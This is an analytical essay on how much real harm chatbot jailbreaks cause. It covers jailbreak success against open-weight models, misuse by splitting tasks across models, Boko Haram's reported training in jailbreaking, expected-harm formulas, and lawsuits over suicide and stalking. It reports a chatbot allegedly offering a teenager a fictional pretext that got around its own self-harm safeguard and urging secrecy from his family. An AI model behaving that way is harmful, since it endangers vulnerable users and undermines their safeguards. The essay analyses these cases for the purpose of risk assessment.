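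The biggest uncertainty is probably who the attacker is. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers in a way that beginners can't. A trained team with its own laboratory already has the practical skill that the trial's participants lacked, so a good answer to one difficult question could help it more. But such a team can also do more without a chatbot, and a trial of beginners can't show which effect is larger. The trial also dates from mid-2025, so it can't show what current models add, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

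### Models whose safeguards barely work

Even if a chatbot's answer would help, an attacker may be able to get it from another model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The model refused all harmful requests made directly, but with jailbreaks it answered between 98% and 100% of them in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. One of the jailbreaks, already public and written for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort.

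The jailbreak tax was also small, as the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding tests. DeepSeek can change the version it runs itself, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

Other open-weight models resist little more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, says safeguards barely hindered its tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. According to the news site The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without objecting when the British institute tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

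These models can't match the newest closed ones. Epoch AI measures the delay as the time since the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now. It uses one index that combines many capability tests and another for cyber skills. AISI makes a similar comparison with its own hacking tests.

| Measurement | Subject | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
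| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to say whether the delay is growing. Based on the two general figures, it may have increased slightly, but AISI had measured a longer delay of 6 to 10 months in cyber skills for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's later cyber figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the delay has grown again since July.

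When closed models are improving quickly, open-weight models that are only a few months behind can still be much less capable. AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had observed. It doesn't claim to know when open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

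#### A jailbreak is worth the gap

As with Grok 4.5 and its better-defended rivals, a jailbreak of a closed model helps an attacker only to the extent that the model can do more than a freely available open-weight model. The advantage is also temporary. Suppose a closed model comes out in January with a new hacking skill, and an open-weight model has the same skill by July. If someone finds a jailbreak in February and the developer fixes it in March, attackers have an advantage for a month. A jailbreak found in August gives them no advantage in that skill. By then, though, closed developers will probably have released a more capable model, and attackers will have a reason to jailbreak that one.

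The same reasoning shows why safeguards can be useful even if open-weight models always catch up. AISI describes the delay before they catch up as preparation time. If a closed model can find a flaw in widely used software in January and attackers can't use a comparable model until July, the software's developers have six months to find and fix it. If attackers jailbreak the closed model in February, the developers lose most of that time.

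Price also matters, particularly to someone who wants to run many attacks. One long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack, but for jobs it can do, an attacker has little reason to pay more and have to find a jailbreak too.

#### When every developer points to another

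The result of the marginal-risk method depends heavily on the baseline, which is a problem when other models are available. Gupta and colleagues compare a model with public tools such as search engines. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the developer ran before releasing Beam, with another model, Kimi K3, as the baseline. Beginners had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using one of the two models. They had no laboratory, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

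Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a reasonable way to test what Beam's release would add to what is already available. It can't show what either model adds to a search engine, because no group worked without a model. Reflection nevertheless concludes that neither model offers beginners material uplift, while acknowledging that the sample was small, contained a large outlier and could not give a statistically significant result. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the trial did not find a clear difference between the models.

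If every developer uses its rivals' models as the baseline, each can truthfully report that its own release adds almost nothing, even if all the models together make an attack much easier. Each model may help an amateur attacker only slightly more than the last, but over many releases these small gains can add up to a large one. Comparing a model with its rivals is therefore useful for judging one release or one jailbreak. To measure how much AI as a whole has added, researchers also need to compare against what attackers could do without AI.

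### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

An attacker may also combine models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who split a malicious task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that often accepts them. The strong model never produces anything it should have refused, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

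In one test, models had to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, never succeeded alone, and the weaker, open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Some pairs gained much less. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus.

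These models are now old, and the researchers used GPT-4 to judge the programs because it was much cheaper than hiring security experts. The exact percentages matter less than how much success increased for the most successful pairs. Jones and colleagues also found that success generally rose as either model in the pair got better, and both closed and open-weight models have improved a lot since 2024.

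Without a jailbreak, an attacker can already use the best unguarded model, along with whatever help guarded models give on requests they don't refuse. This reduces how much a jailbreak adds, but it also means that a model that refuses every harmful request can still contribute to misuse. A jailbreak keeps most of its value when the hardest part of the task is something that no unguarded model can yet do and that a well-guarded model would recognize as harmful and refuse.

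## Who tries to jailbreak chatbots, and how many would do harm

Even a jailbreak that produces usable information that is hard to find elsewhere harms nobody if the person who gets it only wanted to see whether it would work. Many people who have explained why they jailbreak chatbots describe motives like this. People who intend harm rarely explain themselves to researchers, so there is much less evidence about them, even though they account for most of the danger.

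### Curiosity, attention and research

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks online, then asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, students, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

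Most of them jailbroke chatbots in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. Some played games with a set goal, such as getting a chatbot to suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Others worried that AI companies had less control over their models than they claimed, and wanted people to see this. Many liked the attention, and about 100,000 people saw one person's post. Some did it for a living. Most of the rest spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

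Inie and colleagues describe jailbreaking as non-malicious, but their method was very unlikely to uncover malicious motives. They interviewed people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. A fraudster with a working jailbreak has good reason not to post it. The interviews are good evidence that harmless motives are common, but they can't show what share of all jailbreakers would do harm.

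The mix of people who try to jailbreak chatbots has probably changed since then, too. In 2022, an afternoon was often enough to jailbreak a model, but the best-defended models now take experts many hours. People who are only playing may give up sooner than people who want the answer.

The people in the study swapped prompts on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, where anyone could copy them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with no wish to misuse a model may find and share jailbreaks that others then use for harm.

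Researchers who find jailbreaks can't always report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok and got only an automated reply. Bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about chemical and biological weapons, but they require participants to sign secrecy agreements, and many jailbreakers publish on X instead. A researcher may publish for attention or to force the company to fix the problem, but attackers can use the jailbreak in either case.

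### People who want something lawful

Some people jailbreak a chatbot to get legal content that its developer chose to block, such as a sex scene for a novel. Inie and colleagues mention as a precedent that early iPhone owners jailbroke their phones to change the background picture as well as to install pirated software.

There is little evidence on how many chatbot users try to jailbreak them. The number probably depends on the developer's rules as much as on the users, because a chatbot that refuses more lawful requests gives more people a reason to jailbreak it. If a developer stopped blocking violent fiction, jailbreak attempts might fall sharply even if the number of people planning violence stayed the same.

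### Criminals and states

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Other criminals attack a company's own chatbot to reach the money or data it controls. State hackers have also jailbroken chatbots, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state.

Criminals are easier to predict than most attackers because they want profit. A fraudster has no reason to spend a week on a jailbreak unless it would bring in enough extra income to justify the time. A state agency can search for much longer, but it also has trained staff and other tools, so it can already do more without the chatbot.

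### Attackers who may not need a jailbreak

On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

If OpenAI's account is right, the soldier may not have needed a jailbreak, so better protection against jailbreaks might have made no difference. He could ask his questions one at a time, and hobbyists, students and novelists also ask many questions about explosives or ammunition. OpenAI could have refused all such questions, but that would have affected many harmless users, and the soldier could have looked the answers up.

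In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to the German broadcaster DW. A chatbot can help with much of a manifesto without any sign that the writer plans to hurt someone.

Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. But chatbots also became more popular with everyone else, so some increase was likely even if chatbots gave attackers no advantage. A count of plots that involved AI also doesn't show how many involved a jailbreak.

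### The Boko Haram reports

The best-known claim about terrorists and jailbreaks concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, for example, write that it reportedly trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack plans. The claim comes from a single study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026. The many news stories that followed mostly recount her study, so they don't confirm it independently.

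According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival faction, JAS. Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives visited between 2023 and 2025, gave selected commanders laptops, and taught them to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Reportedly, 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

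Both factions also set up special AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each unit had between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit. When a chatbot refused, trained users tried to get around the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help, or switched to another account or chatbot.

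#### When it happened

Small Wars Journal dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, but Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal probably confused the interview dates with the period the interviewees described. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* says the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that only one former member could describe the use of AI in 2025.

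Anthropic did not publish its design for constitutional classifiers until 2025, so most of the accounts concern chatbots with older safeguards. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work on the latest chatbots.

#### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that Boko Haram used chatbots and trained people to do so is fairly strong. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, although different contacts had trained them. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, which helped her gain the trust of people who rarely talk to outsiders. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) adds that her findings support what Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, had begun to find.

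The trainers' identity is less certain. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) recounts a former commander's description of one workshop, where dozens of members sat around a big screen with outside instructors they called "the white guys". Chow says the instructors were likely part of the Islamic State network, while ASIS International states this as fact.

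The evidence is weakest on how much the jailbreaks helped. Former members credited AI with more powerful bombs and better tactics. One said the group once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, then learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. But the foreign trainers, captured equipment and combat experience may also have improved the group's results, and researchers can't separate these causes from interviews.

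According to HSToday, Juelich neither measured the improvement nor claimed that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from her study, that combined improvements enabled operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The two accounts may be compatible, because the quoted claim is about several improvements together, but interviews alone are weak evidence for it.

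Much of the help also seems to have required no jailbreak. Fighters who had seen a film stunt asked AI how to jump a motorcycle over the army's defensive trenches. Juelich told the news agency AFP that such a question isn't necessarily nefarious, but that safeguards should have blocked the questions about explosives. eNCA reports that the fighters practised repeatedly before they made the jump in an attack, so written advice did not replace practical skill, as in the laboratory trial of beginners.

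Some former Boko Haram members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although HSToday notes that the group still uses AI for conventional attacks. Their openness does not show that the group has a weapons project with materials and trained staff. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein argues that AI makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly forecasts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". On this view, Boko Haram's jailbreaks are most likely to cause harm by making conventional attacks deadlier.

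### What discourages or stops attackers

When jailbreaks were easy, lack of skill stopped few people. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people of different backgrounds tried to jailbreak chatbots. People without specialist training could do it effectively, although those who considered themselves more knowledgeable tended to do better. With stronger safeguards, a person needs more skill and time, at least until someone shares a working method.

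Account bans are another obstacle. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can also block related accounts and work with law enforcement. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example also checks users' identities, so a banned person can't easily open a new account. These measures could put off a lone beginner with one name and one credit card. They are less of an obstacle to Boko Haram's AI units, which had paid subscriptions on several platforms and contacts outside Nigeria who helped manage them.

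Attackers can also switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that one company's strong safeguards don't make society safer if other companies don't care, because "we are only as strong as the weakest one". That is a little too pessimistic, since the chatbot with the weakest safeguards may also be less capable.

People who are playing or mildly curious tend to give up first when they meet these obstacles, while someone with a serious plan, money and helpers is more likely to continue. A developer could therefore see successful jailbreaks fall by 90% while the danger falls by much less.

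### Estimating the expected harm

A simple formula combines the number of attackers with the uplift from the jailbreak:

expected added harm = number who try × share who get past the safeguards × (success rate with the model − baseline success rate) × damage per success

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. A 1% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $1, even though each time you lose either $100 or nothing.

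All the numbers in the following two examples are invented. In the first, 10,000 fraudsters each try to cheat one victim in a year. Half get past the chatbot's safeguards, which raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and each successful fraud costs the victim $2,000:

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $10,000

In the second, 20 people try to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Half get past the safeguards and gain the same 0.1 points, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people:

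20 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 1,000 deaths

The fraud example has 500 times as many attackers, but the harm they do is trivial next to 1,000 deaths. A developer that counted jailbreaks would see 5,000 from fraudsters and only ten from people planning mass murder.

The 1,000 deaths a year are a long-run average. The ten attackers who get through add 0.01 successful attacks a year between them, or about one extra attack per century. In nearly every year the jailbreak would cause no deaths, so a few years without any would be little evidence that the estimate was too high.

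The fraud figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each fraudster uses the chatbot to approach 1,000 victims instead of one, with the same gain each time, the expected loss rises to $10 million. For crimes that a computer can easily repeat, the number of attempts may matter more than the number of criminals.

#### How much the second example can change

Nobody knows how many people would seriously attempt a mass-casualty attack with a chatbot's help, or how much the help would improve their chances. The table varies these two inputs and keeps the others the same.

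| Gain in chance of success | 2 attackers | 20 attackers | 200 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| 0.1 points | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
| 1 point | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |

The largest result is 10,000 times the smallest, and the true gain could be zero, which would make every result zero. The damage is also uncertain, and if a typical success killed 100 people instead of 100,000, the original estimate would fall from 1,000 deaths to one. People who disagree about whether jailbreaks matter may therefore accept the same formula and differ only in their estimates of the gain, the number of attackers or the likely damage.

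Experiments are unlikely to measure such a small gain reliably. Suppose the baseline chance is 0.1% and a jailbreak doubles it to 0.2%. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The laboratory trial of beginners had 153 participants in total. Researchers can measure gains on easier steps, but they then have to estimate the effect on the whole attack.

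Even when the total is this uncertain, the formula gives the relative benefit of better safeguards. If they reduce the share of attackers who get through from 50% to 5%, the expected harm falls by 90%, regardless of the number of attackers or the damage they do.

But that holds only if the people who still get through are typical of those who try. Suppose 19 of the 20 attackers would gain nothing from the chatbot and one trained attacker would gain two points. The average gain is still 0.1 points, so the formula still gives 1,000 deaths when half get through. The true figure is 2,000 (0.02 × 100,000) if the trained attacker is certain to get through, even if the safeguards stop everyone else, and zero if they stop the trained attacker. A developer therefore needs to know which attackers its safeguards stop as well as how many.

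#### Measuring safeguards in time

Clymer and colleagues, some of them at AISI, use a more detailed version of this calculation. In the formula above, an attacker either gets past the safeguards or doesn't. In theirs, safeguards cost the attacker time, and the question is how long the attacker is willing to keep going. The yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year and D is the damage per success. The function p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all the attackers. The uplift is the risk with the guarded chatbot minus the risk with no chatbot at all. (In the paper, the equation for the risk without a chatbot uses the success rate for an unguarded one, which appears to be a misprint.)

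Experts estimate most of these inputs, but the time comes from red-teamers, who try to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long it takes them. If an attacker makes r requests at a rate of Q per day, and getting them past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has 60 questions and asks two a day. With an unguarded chatbot, this takes 30 days and gives a 0.2% chance of success. If the safeguards add 10 days, the attacker needs 40 days to reach 0.2%, so someone who gives up after 30 days does not reach it.

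If the safeguards add 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days. Suppose 90 days of work without a chatbot would give a 0.3% chance. The jailbreak then makes the attacker worse off, because it takes more time than it saves. A sensible attacker would stop using the chatbot, but the equation assumes that everyone keeps making the same requests.

The extra time also depends on the kind of jailbreak. If each jailbreak works for only a few questions, an attacker may have to keep searching for new ones. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, and it takes almost no time to find if someone else has already posted it.

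Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose them so that the model tends to overestimate the risk. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so it would not account for any increase if an easy jailbreak tempted more people to try.

The model also covers only beginners acting alone, each with less than $30,000, and treats their attempts as independent. Boko Haram's accounts instead describe teams that received training, shared methods and managed several user accounts. A safeguard that delays a lone beginner by three months may barely delay a member of a team whose trainer already has a working jailbreak.

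The calculation by Clymer and colleagues also depends on the developer having time to react. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk passed the acceptable limit three months later. The hypothetical developer needed only one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. But the researchers assume that a successful attack takes at least two weeks of work. They leave open how to deal with harms that require only a few requests, which an attacker may cause before the developer notices the jailbreak.

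## When the words themselves do the harm

Clymer and colleagues' calculation assumes an attacker who spends weeks turning a chatbot's answers into harm to other people. Those who dismiss jailbreaks because the output is "only text" assume much the same thing. They think text hurts nobody until someone acts on it, and they take for granted that the person who acts is an attacker and not the victim.

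A chatbot's words often lead to harm only when someone acts on them. In 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit in which a victim's widow claims that ChatGPT enabled the attack. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that one of the company's arguments was that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. This is a legal argument, but it draws on the fact that someone else had to fire the gun.

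GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) defines harmful content more broadly, to include advice that helps users harm themselves. GAO adds that content can be harmful when a system merely fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. In these cases, the only attacker may be the victim, or there may be no attacker.

### When the user is the one hurt

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT the previous September, mainly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. (In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 for help.)

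Their filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), describes an exchange in March 2025 in which Adam asked about a method of suicide and ChatGPT responded with crisis resources. When he replied that he was building a character, ChatGPT answered the question in detail. His reply, one short sentence, fits the usual definition of a jailbreak.

But the Raines allege that the pretext came from ChatGPT. In an earlier reply, it had offered to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing, and added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. The Raines argue that this reply taught Adam how to get around the safeguards, and that it shows the system had recognized he might be asking for himself.

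Much of the harm the Raines describe involved no pretext. They allege that ChatGPT, besides providing information, built a relationship with Adam that drew him away from his family. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, it urged him to keep the matter between the two of them. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but the Raines say the company never stepped in.

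OpenAI denies responsibility. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in its November 2025 answer to the court that Adam had repeatedly bypassed the safety mechanisms. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI submitted extracts from the chat logs under seal, so outsiders can't check them against the Raines' lawyers' account of the same conversations.

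#### What the bypass proves

Both sides seem to accept that Adam got past a safeguard, but they disagree about what that implies. Calling a bypass misuse makes sense when the safeguard protects other people from the user, as with instructions for a bomb, but a safeguard against suicide protects the user. A child who climbs the fence around a swimming pool has broken a rule, but the owner put up the fence because children wander towards pools. The climb doesn't settle who was at fault, and it raises the question of whether the fence was high enough.

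A developer could take reasonable care, though, and still lose a user to suicide. How hard the safeguards were to bypass and what the developer already knew about the user therefore matter more than the bypass itself. The Raines say that the bypass was very easy and that OpenAI's systems had months of warnings. If the sealed logs show that Adam had to work much harder than they claim, OpenAI's position is stronger.

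#### Where the case stands

The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, joined the suit with eleven others against OpenAI. OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned someone to run them together.

Several legal questions were still open in May, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). One was whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which matters because the law on defective products covers only products. Others were whether free-speech rights protect a chatbot's output, and whether OpenAI can use Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026, the families were still trying to find out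 whether the law could hold the company responsible, so both accounts of Adam's death remain claims.

More suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general announced on a single day in October. The number of suits is weak evidence of how many deaths ChatGPT caused. Lawyers for other families told the San Francisco court that OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Among that many people, some would die by suicide in any year, with or without a chatbot.

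Some of the newer suits don't seem to involve a jailbreak. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) summarizes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If that is right, stronger defences against jailbreaks would not have helped him. OpenAI would have had to change how the chatbot behaved in ordinary conversation.

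#### A test of six chatbots

A court case concerns one person's conversations. Schoene and Canca (2025) tested self-harm safeguards more generally in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, using six widely available chatbots. In each test, the user first stated an intention to self-harm or die, then tried to get harmful information without ever withdrawing that statement.

Four of the six models failed the self-harm test, and two, Perplexity and the paid version of ChatGPT, failed the suicide test. Those two also adapted their answers to the user's personal details. A practising doctor reviewed the models' claims and confirmed that the information could lead to potentially lethal harm. Pi, a chatbot designed for conversation, refused throughout and gave only sources of help.

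The count of four is probably a little harsh. Schoene and Canca say they set no firm threshold for a failure, and they mark Claude 3.7 Sonnet as failing on self-harm even though they write that it never went beyond high-level academic information. The free version of ChatGPT passed both tests, but its conversations may have moved to a different model when the free allowance ran out, which makes the comparison with the paid version less reliable. All of these models are more than a year old. The results show that some leading chatbots of 2025 could lose track of a plain statement of intent within a few messages, but not how often this happened to real users.

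Schoene and Canca conclude that once a user discloses an intention of this kind, the safeguards should become much harder to switch off. They admit that this would not help when a person hides the intention from the start. Blocking the subject for everyone would fail researchers and others with good reasons to ask. They suggest, as one option, giving people different access according to their credentials.

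### Why "available elsewhere" is a weak reply

The objection that someone could find the same information in a library is strong for weapons but much weaker when the user is in crisis, chiefly because of time. An extra afternoon of searching makes little difference to a person planning an attack over several months, but in a suicidal crisis that delay may be enough for the impulse to weaken or for somebody to come home.

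Schoene and Canca similarly write that distraction and delay between thought and action can prevent impulsive harm, citing a 2010 review of suicide prevention through limits on access to methods. The review is older than today's chatbots, so applying it to their answers is an inference, though a reasonable one. Schoene and Canca also grant that the information exists on research sites such as PubMed, but it's harder to find and understand there, and it isn't tailored to the person asking.

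The baseline also has to include other people. Without the chatbot, a teenager might have searched the web, but might also have told a parent. If the Raines are right that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother, it not only supplied information but also took away a source of help. Comparing ChatGPT's answers with a search engine's results would not capture that loss.

None of this means a chatbot should end the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide. A person who gets only a refusal may turn to a website that offers no help. Even by the Raines' account, ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that Adam reach out to someone. A chatbot that withholds dangerous details but keeps encouraging users to reach out could leave some of them better off than no chatbot would.

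The usual conditions change considerably when the user is the victim. Whether the output is usable still matters for information about methods, but encouragement can do damage without being correct or specific. Uplift still matters if it is measured against what would probably have happened during the crisis, not what the person could have found eventually. There is no longer a separate attacker, so measures aimed at attackers are poorly suited to this case. Banning a suicidal teenager's account protects nobody else and may remove one of the few places where the teenager talks about feeling suicidal.

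### Content that is wrong in itself

Producing some material is wrong in itself, and the clearest example is sexual material about children. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most misuse depends on context the model can't see, but they make an exception for content that is "intrinsically problematic regardless of what someone does with it". They give AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an example and consider it important to train models to refuse requests for it. They put reproducing memorized copyrighted text in the same category.

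Their original example was intimate images of people who had not consented. They corrected this in a footnote after a reader pointed out the mistake. A model asked for a nude picture of an adult can't tell whether that adult agreed to it, so it would have to refuse all intimate images to refuse every one made without consent. By contrast, nothing about the person asking could make sexual material about a child acceptable.

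The correction concerns only what a model can know, so the images are no less harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor still think a blanket refusal to produce nudes is worth its drawbacks, and many developers have adopted one. Refusing a harmless request does fairly little damage, because people can do without AI-generated nudes more easily than help writing emails. A jailbreak that defeats the blanket rule can cause real harm, even though many of the requests the rule blocks are innocent.

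Hardly any of the usual conditions apply to sexual material about children. The output doesn't need to be accurate or complete, and the request is itself the attacker's act. Producing the material is wrong regardless of uplift, though uplift still affects how much a safeguard achieves. A company whose model refuses has avoided taking part, which is worth something, but if the person turns to an open-weight model, the total amount of material may be the same.

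#### Abuse aimed at a named person

Abuse of a particular person fits this category less well, because its harm usually depends more on context. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend, who was stalking her, used ChatGPT to write clinical-style psychological reports about her. According to the filing quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), he meant them to humiliate and isolate her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* adds that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

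A psychologist might ask for help with a similar report, so a model can't always detect the abuse from the request. The man also had to send the reports before they could hurt Doe in this way. An attacker therefore still has to act, although forwarding a document takes no special skill or materials.

A recipe has to be correct to be usable, but a stalker needs only a convincing document, and a false one may do more damage than a true one. Scoring methods that reward convincing but wrong answers would be more accurate for this kind of harm.

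The question of uplift applies fully here, since anyone can write lies about a former partner by hand. Doe's lawyers seem to have expected that objection. They argue that ChatGPT let the man produce long, authoritative-looking documents in greater volume and faster than he could have otherwise, which made the harassment much harder to contain. This is plausible, but it is one side's claim. The lawyers also say that OpenAI designed the model never to refuse requests, and if it complied that readily, he did not need a jailbreak.

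### When the operator is embarrassed

In January 2024, London musician Ashley Beauchamp tried to find a missing parcel through the chatbot of DPD, a delivery company. By his account in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* (2024), the bot couldn't tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's number. To amuse himself, he asked it for a joke, then for poems about how bad DPD was, and he also got it to swear. Fortune (2024) reports that the bot called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". His post got nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends.

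Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear* reports that DPD told the BBC an error had occurred after a system update and that the company had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. If the update had removed a safeguard, Beauchamp may have had few restrictions to bypass.

The output had no ordinary use, since anyone could have written a rude poem about a delivery company. People shared this one because it came from DPD's own chatbot, and Beauchamp could not have produced that alone. The uplift therefore came entirely from the source of the words. For the poem to do harm, somebody also had to publish the screenshots, but the "attacker" was an annoyed customer with no plan to harm anyone.

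Outsiders have little reason to prevent this kind of harm for its own sake. DPD had chosen to use the bot and bore most of the loss, and the jokes drew attention to a real problem, which was that a customer had been unable to get help. The bot only insulted DPD, whereas one that promises a refund may cost its operator money. A firm has a better claim to sympathy when the screenshot misleads people. Someone might spend hours getting a careful firm's bot to make a racist remark and then present it as typical, and the firm's staff could suffer for something that no ordinary customer would ever see. Even then, the remedy is mostly to publish the whole conversation.

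Reputational damage matters more for its effect on what companies choose to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers have an incentive to find and correct "dangerous" output to avoid bad press. They have less incentive to look for misuse that they could not prevent, since they would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. A company that follows this incentive may spend heavily on stopping its chatbot from swearing, because users can easily share screenshots of it, and too little on slow, private harm that a screenshot would not show.

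The cases of Beauchamp and Doe fit that worry. DPD switched off its bot immediately after a public joke. Doe alleges that she privately reported her stalker to OpenAI in November 2025, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing. After she sued in April 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had suspended the relevant accounts. The two companies are very different and Doe's allegation is contested, so these cases can't establish a pattern. But an embarrassed operator can usually protect itself, while a person in Doe's position depends on the operator to act.

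## Chatbots that hold data, money or authority

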